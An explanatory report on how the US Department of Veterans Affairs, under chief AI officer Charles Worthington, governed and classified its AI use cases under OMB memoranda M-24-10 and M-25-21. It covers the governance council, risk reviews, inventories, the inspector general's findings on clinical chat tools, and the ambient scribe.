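# Charles Worthington and AI risk management at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

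## Worthington's office and VA's AI Governance Council

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care, benefits and burial services to US military veterans. It has more than 400,000 employees, and most of its artificial intelligence (AI) is used in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs its hospitals and clinics. Charles Worthington was VA's chief technology officer and later also its chief AI officer (CAIO), responsible for coordinating and promoting the department's use of AI and managing its risks. He held both posts until March 2026.

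As CAIO he worked under two successive sets of rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Both require agencies to apply extra safeguards to AI that can affect people's safety or rights, but they categorize that AI differently and assign a different share of the decisions to the CAIO personally.

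### Career and order of events

Worthington is a software developer and product designer. He entered federal service in 2013 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, on a program that brings technologists into government, and then became an adviser to the federal chief technology officer. In that job he helped create the US Digital Service, a White House technology team that grew out of the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. He worked there for nearly three years, for a time as acting deputy administrator, according to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*. He moved to VA in May 2017, when the department had no office of the chief technology officer. By the time he left, that office had more than 100 engineers, designers, architects and product managers. Much of his earlier work at VA was on ordinary digital services,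 such as the 2018 relaunch of VA.gov and a 2021 mobile app.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made AI a formal part of Worthington's job by requiring federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO). His new title first came up in public at a House subcommittee hearing on 15 February 2024, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*. VA then had more than 100 AI use cases (specific applications of AI), about 40 of them in operation. OMB defined the CAIO's role six weeks after the hearing, when it issued M-24-10.

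In September 2024, *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Worthington, 2024) described how the department would list its AI, review it and, if necessary, shut it down. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place. On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for OMB's AI policies to be revised. The resulting memorandum, M-25-21, gave agencies a new 365-day period, ending on 3 April 2026, to document their safeguards.

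Worthington left before that deadline. He announced on 12 March 2026 that he was stepping down, and did not name his next employer. According to MeriTalk's *VA CTO CAIO Charles Worthington Departs Agency* (2026), VA divided his two posts between George Waddington, who became acting chief technology officer on 16 March, and Kimberly McManus, Worthington's deputy for AI, who became acting CAIO. McManus was still acting CAIO in September 2026, when MeriTalk reported on a speech of hers. VA's 2025 public inventory of AI use cases had 367 entries, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure*.

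### What M-24-10 required

OMB based M-24-10 on Executive Order 14110 and two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed it. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), addressed a fairly narrow problem, the harm that can result when an agency relies on AI output to inform or carry out its decisions. It left general privacy and cybersecurity questions to the existing rules for government software, and it did not cover national security systems or most research.

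Every agency that the memorandum covered had to designate a CAIO within 60 days. Within 180 days, and every two years after that until 2036, it had to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use or expect to use AI of the relevant kind. It also had to send OMB an inventory of its AI use cases at least once a year and post a public version. For AI in the two risk categories, it had to apply minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight, or stop using the AI. Large agencies, including VA, also had to set up a governance board of senior officials within 60 days and publish an AI strategy within a year.

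The first of the two risk categories, safety-impacting AI, covered AI whose output drives actions or decisions that could significantly affect safety, including human life and well-being. The second, rights-impacting AI, covered AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

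### The duties of the chief AI officer

Young gave CAIOs 21 duties in three groups. The ten coordination duties included serving as the agency head's senior adviser on AI, setting up AI oversight processes, keeping the inventory, writing the compliance plan and the strategy, advising on budgets and staffing, and representing the agency on the government-wide council of CAIOs.

Another four duties concerned innovation: finding good uses for AI, removing barriers to them, sharing code and data, and advocating for AI inside the agency and in public. The remaining seven concerned risk. The CAIO had to run a program for identifying and managing AI risks, make sure someone measured how AI performed in use, oversee compliance, and help decide which uses counted as safety-impacting or rights-impacting. He also had to set up controls that kept non-compliant AI out of use. One such control was the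 authority to operate (ATO), the security approval a federal computer system needs before it may run. The CAIO was to help the responsible officials weigh AI risks when they granted it.

One official therefore had to both promote AI and police its use. Combining the roles has practical advantages, because someone who knows which tools an agency wants, and what stands in their way, is well placed to spot the dangerous ones early, and project teams can easily come to avoid an enforcer with no stake in adoption. But a CAIO whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts also has a reason to be lenient. As a check, OMB required a reviewer with no direct part in developing a system to examine it before use, although that reviewer could be the CAIO. The agency also had to report exemptions to OMB with their justification and publish a summary of them.

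At VA, the overlap extended to Worthington's staff. His 2024 plan described a small team under him that led both risk management and innovation across the department. In emails that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released under a freedom of information request, he asked to keep a fellow who was running VA's pilot of AI coding tools and also had a leading role in setting department-wide AI management standards. When asking to keep the fellow, he wrote that VA had "very few AI experts", which partly explains the overlap.

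Worthington's other job did not disqualify him under the rules. Young allowed agencies to choose a serving chief technology officer as CAIO if that person had significant expertise in AI. At a large agency, AI also had to be a primary part of the role, separate from general IT work. Large agencies had to place the CAIO in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career management in the US government, or at an equivalent level. The CAIO also had to be senior enough to deal regularly with the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official.

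The CAIO alone held two powers, which he could not delegate. OMB presumed AI to be risky when used for certain listed purposes, many of them medical, but the CAIO could determine that a particular application with a listed purpose did not meet OMB's definition of risky AI. He could also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular application. Both decisions required a written risk assessment of the specific system in its setting, and he had to report them to OMB within 30 days. If an application needed more time to comply, he had to ask OMB for an extension, which could last up to one year.

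The replacement memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), loosened this arrangement. The CAIO alone could still grant waivers and could not delegate that power, but any "appropriate agency official" could make a determination, with written notice to the CAIO. The CAIO could still rule at any time that the use was high-impact after all. Russell Vought, Young's successor at OMB, also told agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use case, preferably those who answer for its results.

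This meant that someone in Worthington's position would make fewer individual decisions and supervise more of other people's. He remained responsible for overseeing compliance, maintaining the inventory and serving as senior adviser, and the seniority rule for large agencies did not change. How far down the decisions moved depended on how each agency read the phrase. According to U.S. Medicine, an unnamed VA AI leader told the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its independent internal watchdog, that VA took the guidance as an instruction to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". "Reasonable" and "appropriate" are close in meaning, but "push" suggests more urgency than Vought's text, which also required officials to be trained and accountable.

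### The AI Governance Council

VA met the requirement for a governance board with its AI Governance Council. As M-24-10 required, the Deputy Secretary chaired it and Worthington was vice-chair. He shared that position with VHA's chief digital health officer. OMB had not asked for a second vice-chair, and Worthington gave no reason for one in his plan. The likely reason is that he expected most of VA's AI use cases to come from VHA. His own team sat in the Office of Information and Technology, the department's central IT organization, and would have struggled to govern clinical tools without a senior ally on the health side.

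Fifteen offices had seats on the council, including the Office of the Secretary, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the three administrations that run health care, benefits and cemeteries, and the offices for IT, personnel, acquisitions, finance, legal affairs and veterans' experience. Their members included the chief information security officer, the chief risk officer, the enterprise privacy officer, the chief diversity officer and the directors of the centers for minority and women veterans. Many members were also in charge of introducing AI in their own offices. OMB wanted such people on the council, but this meant that the council was partly made up of the AI users it oversaw.

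OIG also had a seat on the council, though Young had only asked agencies to consider including it. As a member, OIG can raise problems before a decision is final, but it may also have to audit that decision later. Worthington did not specify in the plan whether OIG would vote or only observe.

The council's first task was to oversee VA's implementation of M-24-10. It approved VA's AI strategy and the policies for reviewing the safety, privacy, security and testing of AI systems. It could take part in tests before a system went live, and it was to check afterwards whether the system had brought the benefits its sponsors forecast. Each year, every administration or office would certify that its part of the inventory was complete and correct, and the council would then give final approval to the inventory and the reviews' determinations.

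The AI Operations Directorate, a group under Worthington, did the daily work, leading both the implementation of M-24-10 and the wider introduction of AI at VA. The council directed and advised the directorate and settled its disputes with the program offices that developed, bought, tested or used AI. For example, if the directorate found the testing of a hospital tool inadequate and VHA disagreed, the case would go to the council. Both sides would be heard, since the directorate's head and a senior VHA official were the two vice-chairs. The Deputy Secretary, who chaired the council, outranked both and had the standing to impose a decision, though the plan contains no voting rule or time limit for such cases.

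It is less clear how the council's final approval fitted with the powers that OMB had reserved to the CAIO. Under M-24-10, only Worthington could decide that a use on the presumed-risk lists fell outside the definitions, but a council with final approval over determinations could in principle overrule him. The two can probably be reconciled, because approval by a more senior body is not delegation and OMB expected CAIOs to coordinate with other officials. Still, VA's plan had no procedure for a disagreement between the council and Worthington, its vice-chair.

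M-25-21 preserved the outline of the board and relaxed the details:

| | M-24-10 | VA's council in the 2024 plan | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Deputy Secretary or equivalent | Deputy Secretary | Official at Deputy Secretary level or equivalent |
| Vice-chair | CAIO | CAIO and VHA's chief digital health officer | CAIO |
| Full meetings | At least twice a year | No stated schedule | No minimum |
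| Procurement, personnel and customer experience officials | Required | Members | Required "when relevant" |
| Equity officials | Required | Chief diversity officer and others | No requirement |
| Inspector general | Agencies should consider a seat | Member | No provision |

Privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, legal and cybersecurity officials kept their guaranteed places. Agencies could again use an existing body, so VA did not need to start over. A week after M-25-21 appeared, Worthington drafted a message about it to the council's members. Although he was vice-chair, he could not send it on his own authority, so on 10 April 2025 he asked senior officials for their concurrence. The Department of Veterans Affairs emails show him asking again on 22 April.

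It is unclear what happened to the council after that. OMB's deadline for a board under M-25-21 was the start of July 2025. In October, VA's new AI strategy, *Building the Future* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025), described the department's AI governance as "nascent but growing" and mentioned an "AI executive group" that coordinated work across the administrations and staff offices. It listed formal collaboration through "an AI governance council or similar mechanism" as a future step. The council may have stopped meeting by then, or may have continued informally while VA prepared a new charter. Either way, VA was still planning to formalize the kind of body that Worthington had presented thirteen months earlier as the department's principal authority on AI safety, privacy and security.

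## How VA sorted its AI uses by risk

VA had to decide which of its AI use cases needed OMB's safeguards. Those in the risk categories required testing, monitoring and human oversight, while the rest usually required little more than an entry in the inventory. VA had to classify more than 200 use cases in the last months of 2024, and again under different rules in 2025.

### OMB's definitions and presumptions

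For AI to be safety-impacting under M-24-10, its output had to produce an action or serve as a principal basis for a decision. Young's memo covered the safety of human life and well-being (including mental health and workplace hazards), the climate and environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as high-value property and classified information.

The principal-basis test also applied to rights-impacting AI, but the decision or action had to concern a specific person or entity, whereas potential for harm was enough under the safety definition. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities in areas such as housing, credit and employment, or on access to critical government services, including health care. A medical tool could easily meet both definitions.

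OMB did not say how much an output must influence a decision to be "a principal basis" for it, though the wording implies that a decision can have more than one. Agencies had to look at how people used each output, so the same software could meet the test in one use and not in another. A program's reading of a scan is a principal basis for a diagnosis if a radiologist relies on it to make one, but the program does not meet the test when a clerk uses it to file old scans. A risk score that a doctor reads alongside a patient's history and test results is harder to classify.

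To make such cases easier to decide, OMB listed purposes for which it presumed AI was covered. The presumption applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, a lower standard than being a principal basis for that outcome.

VA was unusually exposed because the safety and rights lists both included the same long medical entry, word for word. It covered diagnosis, treatment choice, the medical functions of devices, health-risk assessments, and decisions about access to medication. It also covered assessing suicide risk, detecting mental-health problems, and flagging patients for intervention. The rights list also included decisions about eligibility for government benefits and the detection of benefit fraud, so it covered VA's other main line of work, benefits.

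REACH VET, for example, is a predictive model that VA has used since April 2017. It identifies the veterans in the top 0.1% of suicide risk so that staff can direct prevention efforts to them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The listed purposes of suicide-risk assessment and flagging patients therefore both apply to it. VA officials told the outlet that such tools only support clinicians' outreach. That fairly describes what happens once a clinician has a name, but the model largely determines which names clinicians get. It can be a principal basis for deciding whom to contact without being one for deciding what care to give.

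### The three-step review

VA first had to identify its AI uses. It sent a department-wide memorandum asking owners of AI use cases to submit them, and senior members of the AI Governance Council followed up in their own offices. According to Worthington's September 2024 plan, VA also contacted the owners of every use case in its 2022 and 2023 inventories. His team began to build AI checks into existing processes, such as the ATO and requests for new software, to find tools nobody had reported.

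The review had three steps. First, the owner of a use case filled out a short intake form, which reviewers used to decide whether M-24-10 applied. They excluded software that did not meet the definition of AI, as well as research with no operational use. Owners of the remaining use cases then answered a longer questionnaire that OMB required, and reviewers used the answers to decide whether the AI was safety-impacting, rights-impacting or both. If it was neither, the review ended. Otherwise, the owner completed an additional questionnaire, and reviewers judged whether the use case met the minimum practices.

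Some reviewers came from Worthington's team, and VA's administrations and offices appointed their own. Within VHA, the National AI Institute, a small unit that promotes and studies medical AI, was working on a system in which representatives of VHA's regional hospital networks would review AI in their own regions. Worthington's team, the institute or both were to train all reviewers. After the reviews, each administration or office gave its certification, and the council gave final approval.

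Worthington expected the first year's reviews to be mainly manual, with reviewers reading the evidence for each use case and making a qualitative judgment. They would be guided by a high-level rubric that VA was still developing when he published the plan. He left standardization and automation for later years, reasoning that AI standards were still unsettled, particularly in health care. He probably had little choice, with the 1 December deadline less than three months away, but different reviewers could easily have reached different conclusions about similar tools.

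VA adopted OMB's definitions and then worked through a representative set of possible use cases, deciding jointly whether each was safety-impacting, rights-impacting or both and recording the reasons in a document. The council reviewed the document, which became the primary reference for these decisions. Worthington cautioned that the examples were not exhaustive and said VA would add to them. This is a sensible way to apply a vague test, because a reviewer can compare a new tool with a settled example more reliably than with the phrase "principal basis". The document's value depends on how well its examples anticipate the tools that staff later use.

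Reviewers also had to consider each system as a whole and compare it with the non-AI alternative. This comparison is often the right one in a hospital, since an imperfect model may still miss fewer sick patients than the manual process it replaces. It is less suited to classification, because a tool that outperforms the old process can still be a principal basis for decisions about someone's treatment, and OMB's definitions made no exception for improvements. The comparison fits better in the third step, where an agency had to show that a tool's benefits outweighed its risks. Worthington wrote only that VA would make it "when making determinations", which could refer to classification or the third step.

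The review was also weak because it relied on owners to report their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2025 that VA had still not implemented GAO's recommendation to update the AI inventory. The VA Office of Inspector General reported in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) that VHA offices and field staff could also develop or acquire AI without formal approval from either Worthington's team or the National AI Institute. Consulting either group was optional. Worthington's plan to catch unreported tools through existing approvals may have reduced the problem, but it evidently did not give his team control over what VHA adopted.

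### Determinations before and after April 2025

Under M-24-10, only Worthington could remove an AI with a listed purpose from the risk categories at VA. He had to report each such determination to OMB, giving its scope, justification and supporting evidence. He also had to keep a central record of determinations and reassess them if the use of the AI changed significantly. VA had to certify each year that the determinations were still valid.

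M-25-21 let other officials make determinations by written notice to the CAIO, so a listed use at VA could now avoid the safeguards unless the CAIO objected. Vought did not repeat the requirement for a system-specific risk assessment. Under the main text, CAIOs had to give determinations to OMB on request, although the table of deadlines at the end still included an annual report. Agencies still had to publish a summary of each determination and its justification.

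Vought also narrowed the presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category, so significant influence was no longer enough. This makes the presumption partly circular, because an official who considers a tool just one input among many can conclude that the presumption never applied, and then has no determination to make and no notice to send. The shortened medical entry still covered diagnosis, treatment and patient risk assessment, but no longer named suicide, addiction or the flagging of patients. "Risk assessment" probably covers most of these.

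Vought wrote that AI could be high-impact whether or not a person oversaw the decision, so an agency could not exempt a tool just because a doctor signs the note.

In the 2025 inventories, agencies could mark a use case as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' register compiled from OMB's data, lists 110 such entries across the government. VA classed 215 of its 367 use cases as high-impact, but the register's totals do not show how many of the other 152 use cases VA officials exempted by a determination. Officials may also have treated borderline tools as outside the presumption from the start, leaving no determination for the CAIO to check.

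### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

VA reported 227 AI use cases for 2024. OMB's total for the department was 229 because it included two from the Office of Inspector General. VA classed 145 of them as safety-impacting, rights-impacting or both.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Safety- or rights-impacting | High-impact |
| VA use cases | 229 | 367 |
| VA use cases in the risk category | 145 (63%) | 215 (59%) |
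| Use cases across the government | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Use cases in the risk category across the government | 351 | 445 |
| VA's share of the government's risk-category total | 41% | 48% |

Nextgov/FCW's early report, *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), put VA's share of safety- and rights-impacting AI uses in 2024 at about 64%. This was correct at the time, when OMB had counted 227 such uses across 37 agencies. (By coincidence, VA's total number of AI uses of every kind was also 227.) By 23 January 2025, four more agencies had reported, including the Department of Justice with 124 such uses. This reduced VA's share to 41%, according to the later count in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), but VA still had more such uses than any other agency.

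VA's inventory grew from 229 AI use cases in 2024 to 367 in 2025, but the number deployed rose only from 130 to 138. The 2025 total also included 136 use cases still in development or acquisition, 21 pilots and 72 retired use cases, according to MeriTalk. The share that VA classed as risky fell slightly, but the fall is hard to interpret because the definition changed between the two inventories.

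The trade publication U.S. Medicine reported 367 use cases, 253 of them in VHA, and added that "of those, 68% were considered high-impact". The 68% must refer to VHA's 253 use cases, which gives about 172 high-impact uses. If it referred to all 367, VA would have had about 250, but the inventory contains 215. Subtracting VHA's 172 from that total leaves about 43 high-impact uses among the 114 in the rest of the department, or 38%.

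Some of VA's high-impact AI uses were in benefits and customer service. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a high-impact tool that fills in parts of the forms claims processors use for toxic-exposure cases. VA reported that the tool had helped with more than 181,000 forms and was 98.12% accurate. VA also classed the public chatbot on VA.gov as high-impact, although it is meant to help veterans find information and complete tasks.

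VA said it had a large number of covered uses in 2024 because many were medical devices with AI features that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared for sale. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that these had undergone the same testing as devices in other hospitals. The devices account for a good part of the high number, because OMB presumed the medical functions of devices to be covered and VHA is the country's largest integrated health care network. However, VA did not say how many of the 145 covered uses were such devices. FDA clearance also does not replace OMB's safeguards, which required agencies to test AI under conditions similar to those of actual use.

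VA's figures are also hard to compare with other agencies'. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more AI use cases than VA in 2024 but classed only four of its 271 as safety- or rights-impacting. In 2025, high-impact uses made up 59% of VA's inventory, 36% of the Justice Department's and less than 1% of Health and Human Services', according to FedScoop. VA treats patients on a large scale, which explains some of the gap. But each agency applied the definitions to itself, and an agency that reads them strictly will appear to have riskier AI than one that reads them loosely. VA's high count therefore partly reflects how seriously its reviewers took the medical presumptions.

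### The chat tools VA did not class as high-impact

That reading is harder to defend for VA's two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff can use both with patient information. A clinician enters clinical details and an instruction, or prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. VA did not class either tool as high-impact. OIG examined their clinical use between October 2025 and February 2026, while Worthington was still CAIO.

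VA's AI leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and stressed the individual user's responsibility. OIG rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text, such as a draft record of a patient's visit, rather than finding existing pages. It also pointed out that VA had classed its ambient scribe, which drafts notes from clinical conversations, as high-impact. Most of the clinical prompts OIG found had a similar function.

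VA can reasonably argue that a draft note that a doctor reads and corrects may not be a principal basis for any treatment decision. After OIG's first warning, a VA spokesman told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool. OIG made much the same argument about its own use of AI. Its inspectors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, checked the output against the originals, and concluded that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

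But the argument would apply equally to the scribe, whose notes clinicians can also correct, and VA did not accept it there. It also doesn't fit summaries well. If a tool leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, a doctor who reads only the summary won't see an error to correct. OIG cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues in which AI invented material at a rate of 1.5% and omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. The researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or care if nobody caught them. These rates do not come from VA's tools, for which OIG gave no error rates.

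OMB's unit of review was the use case, meaning one application of AI to one purpose, which is hard to apply to a chat tool because its users can put it to many purposes. When VA published its 2024 inventory, Worthington described the chatbot it was piloting as a help with "basic administrative tasks". A reviewer considering only that purpose would have had good reason to leave the chatbot out of the risk categories. Drafting clinical notes with the same tool is a different use case and needed a separate review.

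The classification also affected what the public could see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did not require agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually, but it did require them to list any high-impact use. Oliverio found Copilot Chat among the commercial products in VA's disclosure, where VA reported that more than 50,000 staff used such products.

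OIG's best evidence of clinical use came from an application that two VHA employees had built for sharing prompts, hosted on a staff site run by Worthington's team. It contained 135 prompts, and OIG categorized 79 of them as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. This is good evidence that staff used the tools, or at least meant to use them, for patient care. The clinical share of all chat use at VA could differ from the 59% found among these prompts, because staff chose which ones to upload and may have been more inclined to share a carefully written template for a clinical note than a request to tidy up an email. Some prompts may also have been used far more than others.

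OIG acknowledged that there was no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The best evidence it had was activity on two discussion sites, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Those numbers show a lot of interest in AI, but they include staff with no clinical role and probably count some people twice.

OIG also could not tell whether the tools had harmed anyone. VHA records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the Defense Department's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, and VA could not identify records that staff had written with AI, so a mistake that began in a chat tool would look like any other. The absence of reports is therefore very weak evidence that the tools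 were safe. In his 2024 plan, Worthington had counted VHA's patient safety systems among VA's existing protections, writing that they "apply to AI systems as well".

VHA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Department's health agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes but did not get a formal decision. The center also had little contact with the people introducing the tools. The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) considered this urgent enough to publish a warning in January 2026, before finishing its work. That memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA then gave the center a place on a VHA subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize AI-related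 incidents.

In its final report of June 2026, OIG recommended that VHA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it would permit and who would oversee them, evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should also apply to the chat tools, and include AI risks in its patient safety programs. John Bartrum, the Under Secretary for Health, agreed with the last two recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. He promised guidance on testing before use, impact assessments, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use.

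These measures closely resemble the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but Bartrum did not commit VA to classifying the tools as high-impact, which would have made the practices mandatory. His target date for all three recommendations was April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for documenting safeguards on high-impact AI.

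## The required safeguards and the exceptions to them

Once VA placed an AI use in one of OMB's risk categories, its owner had to show that the use met the minimum practices. M-24-10 required nine practices for all safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. Many medical tools were in both categories, so much of VA's covered AI probably had to meet all fifteen.

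### M-24-10's fifteen practices

An agency had to follow five practices before using the AI. It had to write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the ways it could fail, the people most affected, and the quality of its data. It also had to test the AI in conditions close to real use, and someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the assessment and test results. Young told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

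For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to consult affected communities and check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups. A model that predicts suicide risk could be accurate overall and still miss many women at risk, since most veterans are men. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

Six more practices applied during use. The agency had to monitor the AI's performance, review its risks, respond to new ones, train the people operating it, and add human oversight to decisions that could significantly affect rights or safety. For rights-impacting AI, it also had to watch for discrimination that emerged after deployment. The agency had to review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification, retesting the AI in real conditions each time. Training had to address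 automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

The other four practices were for the people affected. The agency had to describe each covered use in plain language in its inventory and give reasonable notice to people dealing with a service that relied on the AI. If rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to tell the person. Where practicable, it also had to offer human reconsideration and a way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human. Tools used only to detect fraud were exempt from the opt-out requirement, and a CAIO could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or impose undue hardship on the agency.

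### M-25-21's seven practices

Vought cut the list to seven safeguards for all high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. These include some of the older duties.

| M-24-10 practice | Applied to | Under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | All covered AI | Kept, with a cost analysis and signed risk acceptance added |
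| Testing in real-world conditions | All covered AI | Kept as testing before deployment |
| Independent evaluation | All covered AI | Part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | All covered AI | Kept |
| Risk review at least once a year | All covered AI | Periodic review, with no fixed minimum |
| Mitigation of new risks | All covered AI | Part of monitoring |
| Operator training | All covered AI | Kept |
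| Human oversight | All covered AI | Kept |
| Public notice in plain language | All covered AI | No separate duty, though the public inventory continues |
| Assessment and reduction of disparities | Rights-impacting AI | Impact assessment covers data on protected groups and planned measures against unlawful discrimination |
| Consultation of affected communities | Rights-impacting AI | Option for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
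| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting AI | Part of monitoring, as possible violations of civil rights law |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |
| Human reconsideration | Rights-impacting AI | Kept as appeals, for all high-impact AI |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |

OMB's revised rules kept most of the technical safeguards but fewer of the protections for people affected by AI. Veterans no longer had a general right under these rules to learn that AI had contributed to an adverse decision, or to ask for a human instead. Appeals, however, now extend to AI that would previously have counted only as safety-impacting.

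M-25-21 also changed the independent review. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer records concerns in the impact assessment, and another official reads them and signs to accept the risk. This makes a named person answerable for the decision, which M-24-10 did not clearly do. But Vought encouraged agencies to give this role to officials responsible for the results of the AI use, who may be keen to go ahead.

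### The ambient scribe

The tools VA classed as high-impact include its ambient scribe, which listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. Applying the seven practices to the scribe shows which ones suit this kind of tool.

Before deployment, VA would have to test the scribe on realistic visits, comparing its notes with what people said. Agencies often lack access to a vendor's model, so Vought allowed them to test by examining outputs or by giving the vendor evaluation data. The impact assessment would compare the scribe with the existing process of clinicians writing their own notes, and would cover privacy, costs and the data used to develop the tool. A VA reviewer who had not worked on the tool would comment, and an official would accept the risk. After deployment, VA would have to monitor the notes, since a software update could change their quality and a scribe that works well in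 primary care might do worse in psychiatry.

Training and human oversight both depend on the clinician, who reviews and edits the draft before it enters the medical record, according to ClearanceJobs. Because the clinician was in the room, they can correct the note far better than someone who only reads it later. Appeals fit the scribe less well, because a draft note does not grant or deny anything and Vought required appeals only "when appropriate". The nearest equivalent to an appeal is a patient's request to correct the record.

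VA officials said in September 2025 that they were surveying clinicians and talking to them to get feedback on the scribe. McDonald reports in *2025 Marks the Year of Tech Talent Reinvention at VA* that they were also measuring clinicians' workload, patients' trust in their care and the scribe's overall performance. VA uses the scribe only with the veteran's consent. This goes beyond the seven practices, which include no opt-out for a fully deployed tool.

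VA was already running a scribe pilot in September 2024, when Worthington mentioned it in his compliance plan. Early sites included Dallas, Kansas City and San Francisco. VA planned to have pilots at ten facilities by the end of 2025, according to GovCIO's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) made wider use conditional on the pilots' success.

The scribe reached primary care clinics in Las Vegas in early March 2026, according to VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation VA’s Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). Providence followed on 24 March, according to Charon's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care* (2026).

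That September, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA wanted a department-wide contract before the end of the year. Eight days later, the vendor Abridge had a place on one worth $775.7 million, according to Pennic (2026) in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*. The contract covers both of VA's health record systems. Robles's title calls the pilots "successful," which could mean several things. Lower workload and steady trust would be good reasons to expand the scribe, but neither would show that its notes are accurate, because a clinician can save time even when a note leaves out a symptom.

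M-25-21 may have exempted the scribe pilots from the seven minimum practices. A pilot qualifies if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies that it may go ahead. People must be able to choose whether to take part where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. A trial at ten facilities with patient consent could plausibly meet these conditions, although Vought set no maximum size or length. It is unclear whether Worthington certified the scribe pilots on this basis. Routine use under a department-wide contract would not qualify.

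M-24-10 was stricter about pilots. It encouraged them as a final stage of testing but exempted an agency from the minimum practices only for controlled tests, or for evaluating a product before purchase if the agency did not otherwise use it in its operations. An AI scribe that writes notes for real patients is already part of operations, so a pilot of one would not fit the second exemption, even though Worthington told a House hearing that VA ran structured pilots to decide what to buy.

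The newer exemption matters for more than the scribe because VA's 2025 strategy encouraged local experiments. Hospitals could use approved tools that headquarters could not yet provide, as long as they registered their pilots. With many small pilots under way, the CAIO's certification is the main safeguard against a pilot gradually becoming routine care without the required tests.

### Extensions, waivers and termination

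AI uses already in operation had to meet M-24-10's practices by 1 December 2024. If a use fell short, VA would first help its owner fix the problem. If that failed, VA could ask for more time, waive the missing practice or stop using the AI.

Only OMB could grant more time. VA had to apply by 15 October 2024 and explain why the use could not comply, what protections were in place, and how it would meet every practice. An extension could last at most one year, and OMB would not renew it after that.

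Only Worthington could grant a waiver. His risk assessment had to show that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, he might have waived a practice if meeting it meant switching off a monitor that a hospital could not quickly replace. At VA, the owner of the AI use first had to answer all of OMB's questions and explain in writing why the use could not comply. Worthington's office would track each waiver and review it at least once a year.

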